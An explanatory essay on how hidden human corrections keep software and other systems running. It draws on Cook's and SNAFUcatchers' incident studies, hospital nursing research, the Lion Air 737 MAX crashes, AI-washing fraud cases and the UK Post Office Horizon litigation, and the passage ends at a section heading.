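# Hidden human intervention in software systems, and what happens when the people leave

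## What does it mean for hidden human work to hold software up?

Large software systems, such as web shops, payroll services and stock exchanges, have people who watch for faults and fix them, often before customers notice. Richard Cook, a physician who spent about thirty years studying accidents in medicine, industry and computing, asked readers how long a web business would go on functioning if everyone who keeps it running suddenly stopped work.

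SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA*, the report of a 2017 workshop, comes closest to a direct answer. It estimates that without continuous effort from engineers, many internet platforms would stop working in days, most in weeks and all within a year. About twenty people attended the workshop, including engineers from Etsy, IBM and the exchange company IEX and researchers from Ohio State University, and they reviewed failures that the engineers had dealt with. The estimate is a judgement by people close to the repair work, who may overrate how much depends on it, but they also see failures that nobody else sees, so it deserves some weight.

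Cook's question separates how often the technology goes wrong from how often anyone outside suffers for it, which a record of outages does not distinguish.

### The terms, and a small piece of arithmetic

An *operator* is anyone who runs, watches or repairs a system in use: an engineer on call, a pay clerk, a pilot. A *hidden intervention* is something an operator does that corrects or prevents a fault and that does not appear in the measures by which people judge the system. If an engineer restarts a stuck server at three in the morning, and the monthly report lists only the outages that customers noticed, the restart is a hidden intervention. *Apparent stability* is the reliability that users and managers see, after all such corrections. The *underlying fault rate*, F, is how often the system would fail if nobody corrected it, and the *catch rate*, c, is the share of those faults that people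 correct before they do visible harm. Then

visible failures = F × (1 − c)

Take two invented systems that each show ten failures a month.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults a month (F) | 20 | 1,000 |
| Catch rate (c) | 50% | 99% |
| Faults that people catch | 10 | 990 |
| Visible failures | 10 | 10 |
| Visible failures if the catch rate drops by one percentage point | 10.2 | 20 |
| Visible failures with no people | 20 | 1,000 |

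A manager who sees only the visible failures cannot tell A from B. Ten failures a month is consistent with any values of F and c for which F(1 − c) equals ten, including a system with ten faults and no one watching it. B's operators make about 33 corrections a day, while A's make one every three days. B is also far more sensitive to small changes in its team. If the operators are slightly tired or short-staffed and catch 98% of faults instead of 99%, B's visible failures double. The same one-point drop in A would be too small to distinguish from normal monthly variation.

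*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes a *fault* (a cause, such as a bug) from an *error* (a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure) and a *failure* (the service departing from what it should be). Many errors never cause a failure. Designers of fault-tolerant computers have long had a counterpart to the catch rate called *coverage*, the probability that a protective technique works, given that an error or fault has occurred. The catch rate, c, is coverage with people as the technique. In these terms, F counts would-be failures, which are faults that have got past the automatic defences and would reach users if no person stepped in, so it excludes dormant bugs.

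How reliable a system is depends on where one draws its boundary. Avižienis and colleagues classify a repair by an outside technician as maintenance, but as fault tolerance if the system is defined to include both the technician and the machine. B therefore has two correct failure rates, ten a month for the software with its operators and a thousand a month for the software alone. People can argue at length about B's reliability without noticing that they have drawn different boundaries.

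The same paper warns about *masking*, which means continuously compensating for faults so that they never show. Masking conceals the gradual loss of the spare capacity that makes it possible, so designers usually pair it with a way to detect errors. An organisation that counts only visible failures has masking without that detection. Three of the four people who understand its billing software could leave, and the number of visible failures wouldn't change as long as the fourth kept up.

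The relation only counts failures, so a misspelt label weighs as much as a lost payment. It treats c as fixed, though overworked people catch less. It also treats F as independent of the operators, though they cause some of the faults themselves by changing things. If the operators left, those changes would stop. But Cook (2018), in *Working at the Center of the Cyclone*, a conference talk in London, said that less than half of the incidents Cook's group saw were related to the latest release of code. That suggests a freeze on changes would leave much of F in place, although older changes may have caused some of the rest. Operators also remove causes as well as symptoms, so their past repairs keep the present fault rate down. B would show a thousand failures in its first month without operators, and later months might be worse.

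### Systems that run while broken

Cook saw reason to think that real systems resemble B more than A. *How Complex Systems Fail* is a treatise of eighteen short points that grew out of work on patient safety and that software engineers later took up. In it, Cook argues that a complex system always contains many flaws, because removing them all would cost too much and because it is hard to see beforehand which of them could contribute to an accident. Several flaws have to combine to cause a catastrophe. Designed safety components block most of the sequences that might lead to one, and practitioners usually block most of those that get further. Cook concludes that complex systems run in *degraded mode*, meaning that they are broken but keep working because they have spare parts and because people make them work.

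Cook uses "degraded mode" to describe the internal condition of a system, whose users may still be getting full service. The phrase can mislead because Avižienis and colleagues use it for a state after a partial failure in which users still get some of the service, perhaps slowly.

The claim has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that a large system always has some faults. This is almost certainly true but not very interesting, since one harmless bug would satisfy it. The strong reading is that the faults are so many and so serious that service would collapse without constant human action, in other words that F is high. In his treatise, Cook moves from the weak reading to the strong one without saying so, and he gives no counts that would show whether the strong one is true.

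The 2018 talk comes closer to evidence for the strong reading. Cook reported having found no large enterprise without at least one significant outage a day, often one that staff rushed to fix before customers could notice. Cook put the usual number of acknowledged incidents at one to five a day, or roughly 30 to 150 a month. That is more than A's faults and far fewer than B's, and it excludes whatever people fixed without acknowledging an incident. These figures are a field researcher's summary given in a talk, but Cook's group had spent time inside these firms, and the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that software mostly runs without human help.

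In a 1996 paper, the computer scientist Tony Hoare asked how software had become so reliable when hardly anyone had proved programs correct mathematically, as researchers in the 1970s had thought necessary. His answers were management, testing, debugging, programming methodology and over-engineering. Surfing Complexity's *How did software get so reliable without proof?*, a blog post on that paper, points out that the list omits operators, and that the word "operator" appears in Hoare's text only before the word "error". The post concludes that Hoare asked about the wrong object, because the system that had become reliable included both the software and its operators. This goes a little too far, since all five of Hoare's reasons are real and lower F. But Hoare left out c, and without some idea of c nobody can work out from a good service record how far F had fallen.

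Another of Cook's points helps explain how a careful observer could miss this work. Operators both make the product and defend against failure, but outsiders notice the production in quiet times and the defence after an accident. So in a month without trouble, a visitor sees engineers releasing features and assumes that nothing fails because the code is reliable.

### What operators can see

Engineers cannot see software directly when they correct a fault in it. SNAFUcatchers explain why by drawing the system in widening circles. Engineers asked to describe their system usually begin with the product, which includes its code, its databases and the servers it runs on. A wider circle adds the tools for testing, releasing and monitoring that code. A still wider one adds the people who use those tools, each with a *mental model*, a private working picture of how the system behaves. The *line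 of representation* separates the people from everything else and consists of screens, keyboards and other interfaces. Every action on the software crosses that line. An engineer types a command, reads the text that comes back, and infers what happened underneath.

Operators act on inferences that depend on their mental models, and those models go out of date because the software keeps changing. This modest claim is more useful than Cook's statement to the London audience that what lies below the line is completely invisible, which overstates the problem. Engineers can read the source code, run tests and watch how the displays change, and few other kinds of operator can inspect their machinery so closely. Chemists also work successfully without ever seeing a molecule react.

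David Woods, a researcher at Ohio State, put this more precisely in what colleagues call *Woods' theorem*, which says that as a system grows more complex, the accuracy of any single agent's model of it falls rapidly. It is a generalisation from watching experts at work, not a formally proved theorem, but the workshop's cases fit it, since in each the engineers found dependencies in their own systems that they had not known about.

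If Woods is right, the catch rate depends on the team as a whole, because no one person understands the system well enough. The team catches faults by combining its members' partial knowledge, and when someone leaves, some of that knowledge may go too, without anyone being able to say what was lost. Engineers find out where their understanding is wrong mostly by dealing with incidents, so an operator who has not had to intervene for a year may be less able to do it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty in 1983 for the operators of automated industrial plants.

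The line also makes measurement harder, because an incident begins when somebody above it decides that one has begun. Cook asked one group for its average repair time and was told about an incident that morning that had taken 37 minutes. When asked to describe it, the same person began by saying that the system had started behaving strangely a couple of weeks earlier. Both F and c depend on such judgements, so any figure for either is an estimate.

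### Designed, informal and concealed help

So far, "human help" has covered arrangements that share little except that a person does the work. Some are part of the design and known to everyone involved, some grew up informally, and some are kept secret.

An on-call rota is an ordinary example of human help that is designed into a system and disclosed. The firm pays engineers to answer alarms, writes rules for calling in more senior people, and names someone to take charge of each incident. Relying on these people is no more discreditable than a hospital's reliance on nurses, even with a catch rate of 99%. Their corrections may still be hidden interventions if the firm publishes its uptime but never counts the corrections. But the firm knows whom it relies on and can find out how much work they do.

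Informal help is unplanned. In the incidents that SNAFUcatchers studied, one or two people usually started on the problem, and others joined in unasked when they noticed. Some bystanders stayed free in case a second failure came while the regular staff were busy. This work doesn't appear on rotas or as a budget item, though nobody is deliberately concealing it. Managers can end it by accident when they move a team to another building or fill everyone's day.

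Help is concealed when somebody knows about the human work and hides it from people who rely on the figures. The best-documented example is in *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, against a company that sold voice ordering for drive-through restaurants. Presto told investors that its product eliminated human order taking and that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%. According to the order, that rate was the share of orders completed without help from *restaurant* staff. In the version built on Presto's own technology, which restaurants began using in September 2022, software transcribed the customer's speech, and workers in places such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered every order. A more advanced version, on trial from June 2023, still needed workers to enter about 70% of orders. Presto settled without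 admitting or denying the findings.

In the terms defined above, F is 100 for the first version, because every order would have failed without the remote workers. If the reported rate is taken at face value, restaurant staff had to step in on fewer than five of every hundred orders, which puts the remote workers' catch rate above 95%. The figure Presto published as a measure of its software was therefore roughly the catch rate of its remote workers. In January 2023 an executive at Presto objected that investors were hearing about 95% accuracy while the "AI is doing NONE of the work".

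Presto's engineers included human help in the design from the start. The executives knew about it but the investors did not, so human help can be a planned part of a system and still be hidden from some people.

In a similar case, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud in April 2025, alleging that he raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). Prosecutors say that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent", that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre made the purchases by hand, and that Saniger restricted access to the internal dashboard showing the rate. The indictment also describes a small, unplanned version of Cook's experiment. According to the news site PhilSTAR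 Life, a natural disaster in the Philippines in October 2021 left a backlog of purchases, and Saniger allegedly had an employee set up a backup call centre in Romania. Saniger has pleaded not guilty, as MLex reported in *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025).

Anyone judging a system needs to know which of these arrangements is behind its record, because the number of human interventions has to come from a different source in each. Where the help is designed in and disclosed, the firm can count its operators' corrections and ask whether it employs enough people to keep making them. Where the help is concealed, the company may have good figures, as Nate allegedly did on its dashboard, but an investor or regulator has to get the company to release them. Informal help is usually not recorded. The engineers who helped without being asked may not remember doing it, and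 even an honest manager who hands over every report on file will give the wrong answer, so someone has to observe the work directly.

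## How do operators keep faulty systems running, and why do the records miss it?

One of the few counts of such unrecorded work comes from hospital wards. Anita Tucker, then a doctoral student at Harvard Business School, followed nurses through their shifts and noted what went wrong and what they did about it. Nurses are in much the same position as on-call engineers. Both have to get a result today from a system that other people designed, and they do it by similar means.

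### What operators do

The crudest method is to restart the system, which clears a wrong internal state even if nobody knows how it arose. In one of the three incidents that SNAFUcatchers reviewed, a company's shared service for building and testing code stopped responding. Engineers shut down every running machine and restarted the service, and it looked stable. Then a queue began to grow, so they restarted the service again, and soon afterwards the original alert came back. Each restart had cleared the error but not the fault causing it, which was in a message server hosted by an outside supplier. The supplier's console showed the server as healthy. The incident ended only when the team moved to a new message server.

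Operators also correct data by hand. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) mentions nurses who had to correct a patient's diet after the previous shift had entered it wrongly in the computer. Anyone who reads the entry later sees the right diet.

Operators sometimes override the normal settings. When one customer of an online service sent so many requests that service suffered for everyone else, the engineers blocked that customer's traffic until the customer could slow down.

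Much of operators' work is recognizing when to do nothing. Monitoring programs such as Nagios raise false alarms, and a brief burst of traffic can look like a failure. The engineers who see an alarm first usually decide on the spot whether to ignore it. If they decide wrongly, they either miss the start of a real failure or waste time on a false alarm. When they correctly ignore an alarm, they leave hardly any record of the decision.

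Operators also ask someone who knows the answer. Harvard Gazette's *When problem-solving is a problem* (2002), an article on Tucker's fieldwork, describes nurses tracking down the physician when a new patient's medication instructions were unclear. But Tucker and Edmondson found that for 42% of problems, nurses turned to people they were socially close to rather than those best equipped to correct the fault. This protected their reputation for coping and spared them unpleasant encounters with doctors and managers. It also meant the department responsible seldom heard about the problem.

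Most of these are *workarounds*, unofficial ways of getting a result that the system should have given, which leave the cause in place.

### Two incidents from the 2017 workshop

The other two incidents in SNAFUcatchers' report were harder to deal with because parts of the system interacted in ways nobody had thought of.

One incident began when someone tried to set up a single test server. The setup failed because the company's stored version of Apache, a program that serves web pages, did not work with a new application. Someone changed the installation instructions to fetch the newest version, believing that this could affect only that machine, but by default the change applied to the whole fleet. Chef, a tool that checked for new instructions every ten minutes and carried them out, began installing the new Apache on several hundred servers, where it failed to start.

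Chef staggered the updates so that the servers would not all change at once. This sensible precaution meant that the site slowed gradually as more servers stopped working, while the engineers wondered how many more they could lose before they understood the problem. They had also lost some of their monitoring tools, which depended on Apache too. Restarting Apache worked, but clearing up all the effects took several hours.

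The engineers later found that automatic updating was broken on a few servers, so those machines had kept the old version of Apache and continued serving pages. If someone had repaired the updating the week before, the site might have gone down completely. One fault can therefore limit the damage from another, and a count of caught failures would credit engineers with some outcomes that were due to luck.

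In the other incident, a normally reliable group of servers was taking far too long to start. Even `ls`, which lists the files in a folder, took minutes. The engineers found nothing odd in the main server, the other servers or the internal network. They rearranged the network to start from a backup server, which seemed to fix the problem until the backup slowed down too. They then began preparing for a major outage.

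The cause was Logstash, a downstream program that received the main server's log messages. It had become erratic and was accepting messages only now and then. Unsent messages filled the main server's network buffer, and then the server's own logging began to stall. This would normally have done much less harm, but the company had also installed snoopy, a program that recorded every command an operator typed, for compliance audits and to help with reviews after incidents. Snoopy held each command until it had written it to the log or a time limit ran out, so when logging stalled, every command hung.

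The fault was delaying the commands that the engineers used to investigate it, and each command generated another log message that slowed things further. SNAFUcatchers call this a *strange loop*, in which part of a system depends on the function it provides. Stopping Logstash relieved the pressure, and the system started. The company had installed snoopy partly to get a better record of what operators did, but it brought their work almost to a halt, so simply recording more is not always a safe way to expose hidden interventions.

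A workshop participant called the kind of vulnerability behind these incidents *dark debt*, after *technical debt*, the programmers' term for shortcuts they take knowingly that create extra work later. Programmers can see technical debt in the code and remove it by restructuring. Dark debt lies in the interactions between distant parts of a system, each of which may look fine by itself, and nobody recognises it until something sets it off. In all three incidents, it had been there for weeks or months before a minor event triggered it.

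SNAFUcatchers expect critics to say that better design, code review and testing would prevent dark debt, and they answer that the builders of the systems that failed had already used those methods. This shows that the methods are not enough, but not how much they help, since nobody knows how many bad interactions they removed. People can also apply the term to almost any surprising failure afterwards, so it can explain too much. But the idea is still a practical warning that even a methodical inspector who checks the parts one at a time will probably underestimate the underlying fault rate.

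### Why the fixes stay out of the records

Another company in the same report used an automated process to release changes to its website up to twenty times a day. Routine maintenance then created a fault that could have blocked all further releases. The company regarded this as a more serious emergency than a site outage. Site failures had become ordinary because someone could always release a fix immediately. The staff were shocked by how much they depended on the release process, which presumably had not been obvious from their usual figures.

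Uptime measures the share of time for which a service is available, so it leaves out the failures that engineers prevented. Incident reports often omit them too, because many organisations don't treat an averted failure as an incident. The companies at the workshop did review failures they had caught in time. Their chat messages survived, but nobody routinely recorded what engineers said to one another in person.

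Preventing a failure can even look like a mistake. SNAFUcatchers give the example of a decision not to open for business because nobody has shown that the system is in a correct state. If the decision was right, no disaster happens and the only visible result is lost trade, so critics can call it needless caution.

Skill adds to the problem. Woods (2019) proposes a *law of fluency*, which holds that people well adapted to their work do it with an ease that hides its difficulty. This is a maxim from a set of slides, and an observer can't infer hidden difficulty from smoothness alone, because easy work looks easy too. But it fits Tucker's observation, reported in the Harvard Gazette, that the most experienced nurses were especially deft at disposing of problems and getting back to their patients.

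Tucker and Edmondson studied 26 nurses at nine hospitals through 239 hours of observation. They counted 194 failures, about one every 74 minutes. Of these, 28 were errors, meaning tasks done wrongly or unnecessarily. The other 166 were problems, in which something the nurse needed was missing or something got in the way. For example, a medicine had not arrived, or an ordinary meal had come for a diabetic patient.

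For 93% of the problems, nurses did only what they needed to continue the patient's care, without telling anyone about the problem or looking into its cause. Tucker and Edmondson call this *first-order problem solving*. In *second-order problem solving*, the worker also does something about the cause. Tucker and Edmondson counted any action that drew attention to the problem as second-order, but only 7% of responses qualified. ISMP's *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies*, a medication-safety institute's summary of the nurse studies, reports only one instance in which anyone changed the system to make a problem less likely to recur.

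The sample is small, and a third of the hours came from one intensive care unit. But the researchers chose all but one of the hospitals for their reputation for good nursing, so bad nursing is an unlikely explanation.

One of the nurses ran out of clean linen on a night shift, walked to another unit and took several sets. Her patients had clean beds within minutes, but the other unit had less linen, and whoever was responsible for the shortage didn't find out about it. To see why a sensible person might do this, suppose that linen runs out once a week, that fetching it takes five minutes, and that getting the supply changed would take two hours of calls and meetings. The unit spends 260 minutes a year fetching linen, so the change would save more time than it took within six months. But if twenty nurses share the shifts, each spends only 13 minutes a year fetching linen. A nurse who spends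 two hours getting the supply changed loses over an hour and a half more that year than she saves, and her patients have to wait while she does it.

The hospitals' staffing made this worse by leaving nurses barely enough time for their required duties. Managers were often unavailable, and 70% of the nurses Tucker and Edmondson interviewed believed their manager expected them to work through daily disruptions on their own. Seven of nine nurses also said they felt gratified when they found a way around an obstacle.

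A quick fix removes most of the pressure to repair the cause, because the nurse is satisfied, the patient is looked after, and the manager hears nothing and may assume that nothing is wrong. At one hospital, for example, security tags kept falling off newborns' ankles, and nurses repeatedly searched the nursery for them.

### Lion Air flights 043 and 610

Aviation has rules meant to prevent faults from going unreported. In Indonesia, a system failure that could have made an aircraft hard to control counts as a serious incident even if the aircraft lands safely, and the airline must report it with minimum delay. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's National Transport Safety Committee, describes how one crew overcame such a failure and the next crew died.

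On 28 October 2018, engineers in Denpasar replaced an angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX. The replacement's readings were off by 21 degrees, but the installation test did not reveal the error. The aircraft had a new control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down at high angles of attack by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training covered MCAS.

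That evening the aircraft flew to Jakarta as flight 043. Just after takeoff the *stick shaker*, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, went off on the captain's side and continued for about 96 minutes, until landing. The captain compared the instruments, decided that the left-hand set was wrong and gave control to the first officer. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat warned that the aircraft was diving. The first officer found the column too heavy to hold back, and the stabiliser kept moving nose-down without any command from the crew. After the third such movement, the captain treated it as a runaway stabiliser, a failure for which pilots memorise a procedure, and turned off the electric trim with the cut-out switches. A few minutes later the captain turned it back on and the nose-down movement returned, so the captain turned it off again and the crew trimmed the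 aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight.

Once the crew of flight 043 had regained control, they had less reason to land early. None of the three checklists the captain used contained an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport. Boeing had records of 30 flights between 2001 and 2018 on which the stick shaker went off. Crews turned back on 21 of them and diverted on three. Flight 043 was one of five that continued.

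The captain wrote in the maintenance log that the airspeed and altitude readings had disagreed and that a warning light for the control-feel system had come on. The entry did not mention the stick shaker, which the captain took to be a consequence of the airspeed fault. It also left out the runaway stabiliser and how the crew had dealt with it, by using the cut-out switches and trimming by hand. Somebody had returned the switches to normal after landing, so the engineer who came to the aircraft could not have seen that they had been used.

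The captain also filed a fuller electronic safety report, which mentioned a trim system "running to the wrong direction". The airline's safety department acknowledged it at about half past eight the next morning, about two hours after flight 610 crashed.

According to Aviation Safety Network, an engineer in Jakarta, working from the log, flushed the left-hand air-pressure modules, which supply the speed and altitude readings, and cleaned a connector on the elevator feel computer. The engineer then released the aircraft.

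A complete entry might not have saved flight 610. KNKT found that the engineer had omitted a leak test, but also that neither the airspeed procedure nor the altitude procedure would have exposed the bad sensor, because neither includes a check of the angle-of-attack values. An "AOA DISAGREE" message would have led to a procedure that includes this check, but a software error had disabled the message on aircraft without an optional indicator. The cockpit voice recorder also picked up no discussion between the pilots of flight 610 about the logged problems. Still, a note that the stabiliser had run away and that the cut-out switches had stopped it would have given the engineer a strong reason to keep the aircraft on the ground. The next crew could also have learned from it the one action known to have worked.

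### Decompensation

In *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, Woods and Branlat describe *decompensation*, in which a system exhausts its capacity to adapt as disturbances cascade. At first the system compensates, so performance stays level while its reserves shrink. When the reserves run out, performance drops suddenly.

The flight recorder of flight 610 shows a very similar pattern. The aircraft took off with the same fault at about 06:20 on 29 October, carrying 189 people. Between 06:25 and 06:31 MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times, and each time the crew, mostly the captain, trimmed it back up. The aircraft was at about 5,000 feet at both 06:24 and 06:29. At 06:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over.

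| Local time | Pilot flying | Stabiliser trim in units (lower is more nose-down) |
|---|---|---|
| 06:25:54 | Captain | 6.3 |
| 06:27:33 | Captain | 5.5 |
| 06:29:41 | Captain | 5.6 |
| 06:30:42 | Captain | 4.8 |
| 06:31:08 | First officer | 3.5 |
| 06:31:36 | First officer | 1.3 |
| 06:31:43 | First officer | 0.3 |

The first officer also trimmed up, but mostly in shorter bursts than the captain had used, while pulling on the column with up to 93 pounds of force. The recording ended one minute after he took control. The case does not fit Woods and Branlat's pattern perfectly, because the collapse came when the work passed to another person, and nobody can tell how much longer the captain could have kept it up. But the reserve was one pilot's ability to keep correcting, and the altitude barely showed how much the aircraft depended on it.

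Machines can decompensate too. In the Logstash incident, the operators' commands ran normally while the main server's buffer still had room for waiting messages. Once the buffer was full, commands took minutes.

A team of operators can produce this pattern if there is a limit on how many faults it can correct, but not if it catches a fixed share of them. Suppose a team can correct up to 1,000 faults a month, and faults start at 700 a month and rise by 30 every month. There are no visible failures for the first eleven months, while the team's spare capacity falls from 300 corrections a month to none. Then 30 failures get through in the twelfth month and 60 in the thirteenth. The real drop is likely to be steeper, because each failure that gets through makes more work for people who have no time left.

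Tucker and Edmondson found that hospital nurses spent an average of 33 minutes of an eight-hour shift coping with failures. Nine out of ten of the nurses they watched for a whole shift stayed on, unpaid, for an average of 45 minutes to finish caring for their patients. Tucker and Edmondson call the resulting balance illusory because the effort wears nurses out and some of them leave. One nurse told them that she would quit the next day if she could find decent work with health insurance, even for less pay.

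## What happens when an organisation denies the human corrections?

The nurses' repairs stayed hidden mainly because nobody asked about them. Horizon, the accounting system of the UK Post Office, also depended on human corrections, but the Post Office insisted that the system was hardly ever wrong. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office demanded it from the *subpostmaster*, the contractor who ran the branch. It prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters.

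Branches began using Horizon in late 1999. ICL, which later became part of Fujitsu, designed and ran it, so the Post Office relied on an outside firm to find out whether a bug had caused a shortfall. Horizon's calculations were mostly addition, but the system was very large. In *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, Fraser (2019), the High Court judge who examined the system, wrote that it handled about six million transactions a day.

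### Balancing a branch

Every four or five weeks, each subpostmaster had to balance the accounts. Horizon calculated what the branch should hold by applying every transaction it had recorded to the cash and stock held at the start of the period. The subpostmaster counted the actual cash and stock and typed in the figures. If the till was short by less than £150, the subpostmaster had to *make good* the difference with their own money. For a larger shortfall, they could instead *settle centrally*, which meant paying the Post Office over time or letting it deduct the money from their pay.

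Horizon had no button for disputing a figure, and its chief architect, Torstein Godeseth, told the court that this was deliberate. A subpostmaster who disagreed had to ring a helpline, and Horizon did not record the dispute. The branch could not trade in the next period until the subpostmaster had completed the accounts using Horizon's figures.

Suppose a customer pays £100 in cash and a fault makes Horizon record the payment twice. Double-entry bookkeeping enters every transaction in two places so that the totals must match. That catches many slips, but it misses this one because both entries are doubled. Only counting the cash reveals that the till holds £100 less than Horizon's records show. The Post Office required subpostmasters to make up such shortfalls, so the subpostmaster puts in £100 of their own money. This workaround makes the accounts look correct but leaves the fault in place.

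### What the High Court found

More than 500 subpostmasters sued in *Bates v Post Office*. The Post Office maintained that Horizon was "robust" and extremely unlikely to cause shortfalls. Its barrister suggested that a subpostmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to lose money in the branch accounts through a Horizon bug.

One dispute was over whether anyone outside a branch could change its accounts. Richard Roll, who had worked for Fujitsu in Horizon's early years, said that he had done so. Fujitsu's witnesses first stated in writing that this was impossible, then accepted shortly before the trial that Roll was right. Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*, made these findings in December 2019:

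| Paragraph | Finding |
|---|---|
| 1003 | Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent |
| 1004 | Transactions that Fujitsu inserted could look like the subpostmaster's own |
| 1005 | Post Office staff could also insert transactions, but only while physically in the branch |
| 1008 | No logs of privileged users existed before 2009, and until July 2015 the logs recorded only when someone logged on and off |
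| 1009 | Fujitsu's separate change records were piecemeal, and staff issued a sizeable share of them after the event |
| 1013 | Fujitsu staff used one powerful support role, APPSUP, 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019 |
| 1027 | The Post Office had issued more than 100,000 manual corrections to branch accounts every year since 2006 |

The 2,175 uses come to nearly one every working day. The experts on both sides agreed that someone with the APPSUP role could do more or less anything to the data. Everyone in Fujitsu's support centre had the role for many years, although internal documents said they should not have it.

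But not every use was a correction to accounts. The experts also agreed that Fujitsu needed remote access for support. An engineer might have logged on to read a file, restart something or change a branch's balance, and Fujitsu's witnesses gave very little detail about which. A record of log-ons shows only that somebody could have changed something. The number could also be too low as a count of interventions, since one session might contain many changes, other roles gave similar powers, and the count starts nine years after Horizon came into use.

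The 100,000 corrections a year also don't reliably show how many bugs there were. The Post Office's accounting staff compared branch data with figures from banks, the lottery operator and other clients, and sent the branch a *transaction correction* when the two did not match. Some of the mismatches came from mistakes at the counter or in the clients' own data. Some corrections were also wrong, including 23% of the disputed ones relating to the bank Santander.

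The 100,000 corrections a year average more than eight for each of about 12,000 branches, and any one correction could decide whether a subpostmaster owed money. They seem rarer when compared with the number of transactions, at roughly one for every 18,000 if branches trade on 300 days a year.

It was also easy to mistake a design fault for carelessness by a subpostmaster. Lottery terminals ran on another company's computers, and for years no automatic feed carried their sales into Horizon. The Post Office issued lottery corrections worth about £22.8 million in 2007, £4.5 million in 2011 and less than £1 million in 2012, when it introduced an automatic feed. Fraser treated the feed as a fix for a deficiency in Horizon, not for careless subpostmasters. It probably does not explain the whole fall, since most of the drop came before 2012, but it did remove a source of error that subpostmasters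 could be blamed for.

Fraser judged the three versions of Horizon separately. The original, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust". The first online version, HNG-X, was slightly better, but its robustness was questionable and did not justify the Post Office's confidence in it. Fraser found a material risk that either of these versions had caused any given unexplained shortfall. The third version, HNG-A, introduced in 2017, was far more robust, and he found only isolated errors in it.

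The experts attributed part of this improvement to the Post Office finding bugs in live use, fixing them and improving its monitoring. A good record for HNG-A therefore cannot show that the earlier versions were good. Even in 2019, Horizon needed far more transaction corrections than comparable systems in banking and finance, and Fraser thought this might be the only sensible way to run it.

### How corrections became evidence of reliability

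The Post Office's expert witness, Robert Worden, counted transaction corrections among the "countermeasures" that made Horizon robust. If a bug took money out of a branch's accounts and a correction later put it back, he did not count the bug as having affected the accounts.

Fraser tested this with an imaginary bug, H, that creates a false loss of £999.99. The subpostmaster rings the helpline, Fujitsu's engineers investigate for some weeks and identify the bug, and the Post Office issues a correction for the full amount. On Worden's approach, H does not count as a bug that affects branch accounts. Fraser called this "wholly artificial and incorrect".

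The court was asking about F, the underlying fault rate, but Worden answered with F × (1 − c), the failures left after people had caught the rest. His measure could be useful to someone running the whole business, who may reasonably care most about errors that last. But the parties' agreed definition of Horizon covered hardware, software and communications equipment, not transaction corrections. Worden also treated an error as "transient" if it was corrected months later, even if the subpostmaster had paid in the meantime. He admitted in cross-examination that his opinion would have been rather different if he had left the corrections out.

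Worden counted subpostmasters' own inspection of the data as a countermeasure. A subpostmaster who spotted an error therefore added to the evidence that Horizon was reliable, and the Post Office could use that evidence against the next subpostmaster who complained. Even on this generous approach, Worden accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs causing lasting discrepancies.

A second mistake in going from "Horizon is rarely wrong" to "this subpostmaster is probably to blame" is to ignore how often theft and carelessness cause shortfalls. Suppose, using invented figures, that 12,000 branches balance their accounts 12 times a year, which makes 144,000 balances. Horizon creates 1,200 false shortfalls, and staff correct 95% of them, leaving 60. A given balance is then very unlikely to contain an uncorrected Horizon error, with a chance of 1 in 2,400. Now suppose that theft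 and carelessness cause another 180 unexplained shortfalls. Horizon errors account for 60 of the 240, so a subpostmaster facing an unexplained shortfall has a one in four chance of being the victim of a bug.

The Post Office kept citing something like the probability that Horizon would cause a shortfall at a branch. It needed the probability that Horizon had caused a shortfall that already existed. Fraser was careful to distinguish the two, and at paragraph 978 he considered the latter.

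Denial also makes errors less likely to be caught. The Post Office issued a correction only when it accepted that the accounts were wrong, so an investigator who assumed from the start that the subpostmaster was at fault had less reason to look for an error. The records then appeared to support that assumption. Fujitsu staff closed some incident tickets under misleading codes, even though the tickets recorded that user error could not be the cause. Counting those codes would have understated how often Horizon failed, and Fraser rejected a summary that Fujitsu had compiled from them as wholly unreliable.

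### The audit data

Horizon did have a better record in its audit store, which held every keystroke made in the branches and was designed to let people read entries but never change them. The Post Office usually relied instead on management data, much of it from a system called Credence.

In October 2012, a dispute arose at the Lepton branch over a customer's payment of a £76.09 telephone bill. Credence data indicated that the subpostmaster had reversed the payment. The Post Office issued a correction, and the subpostmaster paid the £76.09 but denied reversing anything and brought in a forensic accountant. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, then checked the audit data and found that the subpostmaster had not reversed the payment.

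A forensic accountant would ordinarily cost far more than £76, so most people in this position would presumably have paid without investigating further. The Post Office had a similar but weaker incentive not to investigate. Once it had used up an annual allowance, Fujitsu charged it hundreds of pounds for each request for audit data, and some internal documents suggest that the charges discouraged staff from asking.

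The Post Office argued that consulting the audit store before every correction would be disproportionate. Fraser and the subpostmasters' expert, Jason Coyne, agreed. But Fraser saw no justification for ignoring the best evidence in a serious dispute, especially when the Post Office was suspending or prosecuting someone.

The audit store sometimes contained gaps and duplicate entries, and it could not make up for the missing logs of what Fujitsu's staff had done. An investigator trying to explain a shortfall needed to know what happened at the counter and what anyone had changed from outside, but the Post Office seldom asked for the counter records and Fujitsu kept hardly any record of the outside changes.

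### Who knew

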